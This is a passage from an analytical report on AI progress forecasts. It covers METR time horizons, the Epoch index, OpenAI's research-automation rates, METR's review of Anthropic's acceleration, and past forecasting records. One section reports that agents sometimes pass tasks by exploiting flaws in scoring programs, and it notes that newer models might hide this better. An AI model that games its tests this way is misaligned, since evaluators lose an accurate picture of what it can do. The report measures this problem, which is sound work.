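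Length also only partly explains how hard a task is. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range close to METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series and its doubling time

Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and the interval for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

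| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

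The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to cover about 15 months of progress, if horizons double every four months. To find the upper end of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The set also contains few very long tasks, and METR more often had to estimate how long those would take people. According to Lee, David Rein of METR insisted that the estimate was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

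Estimates of the pace differ too. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. They have grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days (tenfold growth a year) to 89 days (seventeenfold). The models themselves hadn't changed, but METR's (2026) estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The usual round figure is now a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

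METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve heading for infinity. This doesn't rule out an S-shaped curve that will level off later, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the fit can't show when the growth will end.

### Objections to the tasks, and cheating

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR's researchers had already conceded that the tasks are unrealistic in several ways. A program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and few mistakes do lasting damage. METR also says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires, like new employees, don't know the code they are working on.

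In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, and he is right that 50% is a low bar for an employee. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same rate, so a stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the trend. That holds for METR's own tasks, but whether it holds for real work will matter later in this report.

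Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs with automatic checks and human reviewers, and corrects their scores. On tasks over eight hours long, it judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. If a model seems to complete half of all 12-hour tasks, removing 16% of its successes lowers its success rate to 42%. On a curve as flat as the one above, its 50% horizon then drops from 12 hours to about seven and a half. This is a large correction to a single measurement, but at recent rates of improvement models would regain the difference in under three months. Cheating affects the trend more seriously if newer models do it more often or hide it better.

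On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. But models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this pattern, since it works best when a computer can check the answer.

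### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that each model has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α(C − D), and Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the published results. METR's tasks became too easy to measure further progress, but Epoch can add harder benchmarks to the index as models master the old ones.

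Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the three highest scores in September 2026 were 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models rank differently on separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

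The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. At that rate, the horizon would double every 3.7 months. The agreement with METR's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons.

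Both measures also lean towards the same kind of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which tests models without outside tools, but it had too little early data to be sure. Epoch's researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

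A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good office work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What OpenAI's and Google's records show

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is better evidence about real work than any benchmark, and it comes from AI research, the job that matters most for whether AI can speed up its own development.

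The averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

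In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Horizons estimated from the ECI would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

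Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Some of the tasks researchers give agents are ambiguous or impossible, and tools sometimes fail, so even an excellent agent can't reach 100%. This can have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to score 80% overall.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of his argument. The table below is based on drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

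| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These numbers are crude, and the second row is especially weak because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Naam's figure for October is also about 16 minutes, but only after his adjustment, so the match is partly luck. Still, the table suggests that he is right about 80% success but that his conclusion doesn't hold at 50%, where the horizon on real work grew almost as fast as METR's. The 50% and 80% horizons moved apart because the curve became flatter, with β falling from about 1 to 0.66. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing many short ones for reasons other than length.

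One possible explanation is that some tasks can't be done. If that were true of one task in ten, correcting October's rates for it would raise the 80% horizon in the table from 16 minutes to 26, but the 50% horizon only from 2.2 hours to 3. Another is that the tasks changed, since OpenAI warns that its staff may have asked models to do different things as the models improved. Researchers who trust an agent more will probably give it harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement. But they also learn which jobs agents do well, and giving agents more of those jobs would exaggerate it.

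The size of the gap is also less certain than the figure of 33 suggests. That figure compares a measurement with an estimate, because the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview, and anything longer has to be estimated from the ECI. People who know a project also work faster than METR's contractors, by up to ten times on the estimate Naam cites. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be a little over threefold, or about seven months of progress at the benchmark rate. But a constant difference in working speed can't explain slower growth, so it doesn't undermine Naam's point about the 80% trend.

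Which success rate to use depends on who checks the work. A researcher can gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time if they read everything it produces. In METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. That is a useful gain, but it comes from one task, where success could be measured by timing the script.

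An agent working without supervision needs to be much more reliable. A new benchmark, ShellBench, tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra did best, but when the testers ran each task three times under identical conditions, it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. Although the agents were very good at mathematics, they failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases.

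### From hours to a working year

The choice between these measurements greatly affects any forecast. Suppose the target is a task that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings, which takes about 28 months at four months per doubling. Starting from 16 minutes, it has to grow 7,500-fold, or about 13 doublings, which takes a little over four years at the same pace and about 13 years at one doubling a year.

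The comparison is not quite fair, because the 16-hour figure is for a 50% success rate and the 16-minute figure is for 80%. The next table shows the two differences separately.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months | At 7 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 16 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 7.0 years |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 4 hours | 9.0 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 5.2 years | 9.0 years |
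| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success: 2.2 hours | 9.8 | 2.4 years | 3.3 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes | 12.9 | 3.1 years | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 12.9 years |

Counting from spring 2026 for METR's figures and October for OpenAI's, the dates run from about the start of 2028, for the first row with a doubling time of 89 days, to late 2039, for the last row with a doubling time of twelve months. The doubling time affects these dates more than the starting horizon does. At four months per doubling, starting from the last row's horizon instead of the first's adds only two years, even though it is 60 times shorter. Slowing from four months to twelve adds almost five years to the first row and more than eight to the last. So Naam's evidence that real-work horizons grow slowly counts against short timelines more than his evidence that those horizons are short.

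All of these dates extend the trend far past any task that METR has timed. The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Over a year, the goal may also change, and someone has to notice. None of the rows includes physical work, so a system that reached 2,000 hours could still fail LeCun's tests with robots and cars.

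### Money, chips and the cost of running models

The table also assumes that companies can keep paying for progress. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. If the median kept growing at 62% a month, it would reach about $780,000 a day per researcher by October 2027. OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices, but no discount would offset a 300-fold increase. Spending on agents will therefore have to grow more slowly, and any progress that depends on it will slow too unless each dollar buys more.

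METR has tried to compare what people and AI models achieve per dollar, using a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, although METR considers this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The spending level at which people became the cheaper choice was between $0 and $3,300, The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Those models are no longer the strongest, but the pattern fits METR's earlier tests, in which agents were cost-effective on small budgets but fell behind people on large ones.

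Training costs may also slow progress. Until recently, reinforcement learning took a small share of the computing power used to train a model, so companies could expand it with little effect on the total. If a model uses 100 units of computing for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, multiplying the second amount by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both stages use 100 units, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. If the recent acceleration came from this kind of expansion, it should fade when reinforcement learning becomes a large share of the total, and the doubling time could move back towards seven months.

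The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He is also concerned about the cost of inference, the computing a model uses each time it answers. A model that does better by writing a longer chain of reasoning costs more on every task, whereas a company pays for training only once. Researchers at Epoch AI have replied that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. This is a good reply about how soon a new ability will spread but a weaker one about when it will first appear, because the first system to complete a year-long task will do so at the prices of that time.

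Physical limits work more slowly than financial ones. Companies have to arrange a data centre's chips, electrical transformers and grid connection years ahead. In its October investigation of Anthropic, METR saw no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms for the following 12 months, according to extracts quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wasn't confident in this, having changed its mind several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't easily check the judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 12 months end in October 2027, so even if METR is right, Ord could still be right about the years that follow.

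## Could AI systems shorten the research itself?

Even if LeCun is right that language models lack an ability essential to human-level AI, they could help researchers build machines that have it. Much of that research consists of reading papers, writing code and running experiments on computers. When LeCun gave his estimate of up to a decade in October 2024, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents now do some of it, so a timeline based on the speed of human researchers may be too long.

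The ten-year horizon is too long by an amount that depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much of the work it can't speed up. The best evidence about the speedup comes from Anthropic, which builds language models, so that evidence may not fully apply to world models.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR considered a marked acceleration surprising because improvements tend to get harder to find and depend on growing computing power.

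According to the extracts Zvi quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of merged code and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though not about particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide data in a few cases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models included three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October.

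METR's main published measurement compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since that date as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. This range is a judgement based partly on evidence METR couldn't publish.

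*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on which models METR includes and how it analyses them, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own models the better guide.

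The choice of models also helps to explain why Epoch's public index has risen steadily since late 2024 without a similar acceleration. Zvi concedes that anyone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

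The starting date also affects METR's comparison. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so it includes months when companies were still selling models without this ability. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from a technical advance that people made. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

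### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on the removed material. The conclusions did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

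Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with METR's opinion and only a small part of the evidence for it.

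Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. It was preparing to go public that month, and investors like companies whose products improve quickly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Yet Anthropic's public figure was lower than METR thought right. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk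 Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It therefore seems unlikely that Anthropic was exaggerating its own speed, at least in August.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR is very uncertain about the number. If the effects of different causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Everything else would have contributed a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

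METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models wasn't the cause. The evidence that AI was the cause is weaker. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

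A simple formula shows how large the difference can be. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

If research labour, from people and AI together, becomes 12 times as productive but the computing power available for experiments stays the same, progress is only 3.9 times as fast. To double the pace of progress without more computing power, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

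Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase would mean for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. In all his models, the gain was more than twofold if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour without adding computing power would speed up progress by 46%.

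People outside Anthropic report smaller gains than its employees do. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing account, in which spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli separately argues that AI gives companies a strong reason to buy more of one of these inputs, computing power for experiments, because it makes researchers more productive and they then have more ideas to test. If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles too, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55%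 of the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because a company can run many more experiments without training its final models on more chips. Tadepalli's argument does depend on Anthropic having expanded its experiments roughly in line with the gains from AI. Anthropic's incentives make that likely but don't prove it.

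The extra computing power could also count as an effect of AI, since on this account Anthropic bought it because AI had made it more useful. The distinction hardly affects how fast a company that can keep buying chips will go. It matters a great deal to a small laboratory that can buy access to the same AI but not as many chips. With a share of one half, AI would directly multiply the earlier pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

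### What the companies report about automation

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, based on its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Such an intern still needs a lot of supervision, as the company's agents needed help with most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

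Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model's errors could affect both the research and the ratings.

In a post that Zvi quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from this index. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Even a straight line through the February and August figures would reach 100% in early 2028. But the index doesn't measure how hard the remaining work is. Researchers presumably hand over the easiest jobs first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

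METR's interviews suggest that "leads" shouldn't be taken too literally. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which could be true even if Claude leads a quarter of the work.

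Kirgis and colleagues examined a more open-ended kind of research in July 2026. In two case studies, they gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the researchers may have judged the results harshly because they had already answered the questions themselves. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that has no automatic test, as agents also did when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations.

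### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

If better AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating without more staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which this would happen. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as researchers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less training compute. One simple measure of this is the cost of matching the 2019 model GPT-2, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

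Past improvements affect how fast researchers find new ones in two ways. They can make further improvements easier or, more often, harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the search. Let a be the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when A rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from better AI. Let c be the percentage change in AI capability when A rises by 1%, and b the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when capability rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without extra inputs if:

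a + b·c > 1

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so efficiency would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year unless the company added staff or chips. If AI became more useful for research and b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up even without more staff or chips. The speedup might not last, because all three numbers can change as the easy improvements run out.

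Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Because these gains compound, 14 points, or about a year's progress at the recent rate, would multiply productivity by 3.3 at 9% per point and by seven at 15%. They describe the calculation as rough and say that the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

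This is compatible with METR's estimate of a doubling. AI can make research twice as fast while the loop is too weak to sustain itself, especially at a company that is also adding chips and staff. But then the doubling won't automatically lead to another, and forecasters who project further acceleration need a reason to expect b to keep rising.

Several shortages could also weaken the loop. If AI can do only part of a researcher's job, for instance because it is poor at judging which ideas are worth trying, the people doing the rest will limit the pace. A shortage of chips for experiments, training or running the AI agents would also slow progress, and a lack of good data might too.

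Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at making its own training more efficient without getting much better at other valuable work. A language-model company could then achieve a self-sustaining acceleration that did very little for robotics.

### What would carry over to world models

Much world-model research, such as the work on Fast-JEPA, is done entirely on computers. AI agents could write the code for such experiments, run them overnight and try variations, much as they do at Anthropic. JEPAs use transformers, as language models do, so agents that can train language models could probably learn to train JEPAs.

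AI agents do best when a computer can score the result, and world-model research has such a score in prediction error. But Alrasheed and colleagues found that better prediction barely extends how far ahead a robot can plan if the planner looks only a few steps ahead. Agents told to reduce prediction error could therefore make very fast progress on something that is no longer the main obstacle. Researchers have no agreed score for whether a machine has discovered useful levels of abstraction. Developing one may be one of the most valuable things people could do to help AI speed up the work.

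Running many robots at once makes data collection less of a barrier to fast research. One robot working eight hours a day would take more than two years to collect RoboJEPA's 6,692 hours of recorded actions, but a hundred robots could do it in less than nine days. Collecting data faster takes money for robots and operators, and AI doesn't make either much cheaper yet.

Physical tests get longer as robots improve. It takes about 600 attempts with each version to tell reliably whether a change has raised a robot's success rate from 95% to 98%. If a chore takes half an hour, that is 300 hours per version, or 30 hours with ten robots. But some tests can't be divided among robots. Finding out whether a household robot remembers in March what a family told it in January takes two months. Researchers also often need the result of one test before they can design the next.

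Judging which ideas are promising is harder to automate, and agents have shown little sign of the taste needed to find the conceptual breakthroughs LeCun is waiting for. They might make up for this by trying more ideas. Suppose one of a hundred ideas is right, and a good researcher finds it after testing ten. An agent that picks at random would need about fifty tests on average, so it would have to run them five times as fast to keep up, and would use five times as much computing power. This could work for experiments that take an hour on one chip, but not for ones that take a month on thousands of chips.

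World-model laboratories will also get the best AI tools later than the companies that build those tools. The Anthropic staff who reported the largest gains were using unreleased models. In another post that Zvi quotes, Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to using their own models as ordinary users have. AMI Labs can pay for a great deal of AI assistance, but it can't use a competitor's newest model until that competitor decides to sell access.

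### A ten-year programme at different speeds

As an illustration, suppose a research programme would take ten years at human speed. If AI makes all of the work 1.7 times as fast, the programme takes 10/1.7, or 5.9 years. If four of the ten years consist of work that nobody can speed up, it takes 4 + 6/1.7, or 7.5 years. Even if AI makes the other six years of work five times as fast, the programme still takes 5.2 years.

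In general, with f years of work that can't be hurried and a speed-up of s for the rest, the programme takes this many years:

T = f + (10 − f)/s

| Years that can't be hurried | 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 times | 2 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

The 1.4 column corresponds to AI causing half of Anthropic's doubling, and the 1.7 column to METR's guess of 80%. Both assume that world-model researchers gain as much from AI as Anthropic does, which is probably optimistic for now. The example also assumes that four years of the programme can't be sped up, but nobody has measured the actual number.

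Assuming a constant speed-up may be too pessimistic, since the tools keep improving. If the speed-up started at 1.7 times and doubled every two years, ten years of work that AI could speed up would take 3.2 years. If AI could not speed up four of those ten years, the total would be 6.3 years with the fixed work last and 4.8 years with it first, because the tools would have four years to improve before the rest began.

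AI tools that speed up research could make LeCun's schedule realistic, but they would also make existing systems more likely to overtake his programme, unless those systems turn out to need the same missing idea. Research on language models needs fewer robots and physical trials, so more of it can speed up. Suppose that each line of research would otherwise take ten years, and that one year of the language-model work and four years of the world-model work can't be shortened. If the rest went five times faster, the language-model work would take 2.8 years and the world-model work 5.2.

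## How well have past forecasts of AI progress done?

Most early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic, but recent forecasts of when models would reach a given test score have more often been too pessimistic.

### The first forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do".

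Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to help Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, decide whether past hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. He thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 prediction, since Simon also said that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This defence is weak, because people would have a comparative advantage even if machines did every job better. If a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at accounts and twice as fast at gardening, it makes sense to leave the gardening to the person. Simon's claim about what machines could do covered all work, and it had failed by 1980. Simon was more perceptive about where people would keep their advantage, since his list began with jobs that require people to adapt to rough surroundings.

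The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1970 he predicted a machine far cleverer than any human for about 1994, give or take ten years. In the 11 years between these forecasts, his central date slipped by 15 years, from 1979 to 1994.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. More famously, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said the journalist had made this up. His denial is believable, because the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what a robot at Stanford could do. The 1970 quotation shouldn't count against him, but the 1967 prediction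 probably should, depending on how long a generation is.

Most researchers of the time published no date. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Few people would say that such a system existed by 2022, fifty years after the survey, so the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a median answer of 50 years, which was further ahead than the median in all but two of ten later surveys. This median is imprecise because respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years, but they were clearly less optimistic than Simon or Good.

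Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. The collection he examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. For about 15 years, a few prominent AI researchers promised human-level machines within 20 years. The field then became more careful, so it isn't true that researchers have been making this promise ever since the 1950s.

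Some early critics did well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the programming techniques of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Its individual parts would have no easily described function, as is broadly true of neural networks.

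LeCun's case against language models has the same form as Dreyfus's and Shannon's arguments, which were right about a whole approach. But critics have also been wrong. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for neural network research nearly disappeared. Larger networks of the same general kind now underlie both language models and JEPAs.

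### A database of 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess the record as a whole in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They had a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from amateur ones, and that both looked much like the 15 that had already failed. They found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

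The conclusion about experts rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that it was possible only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

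Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but the differences are plausible, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

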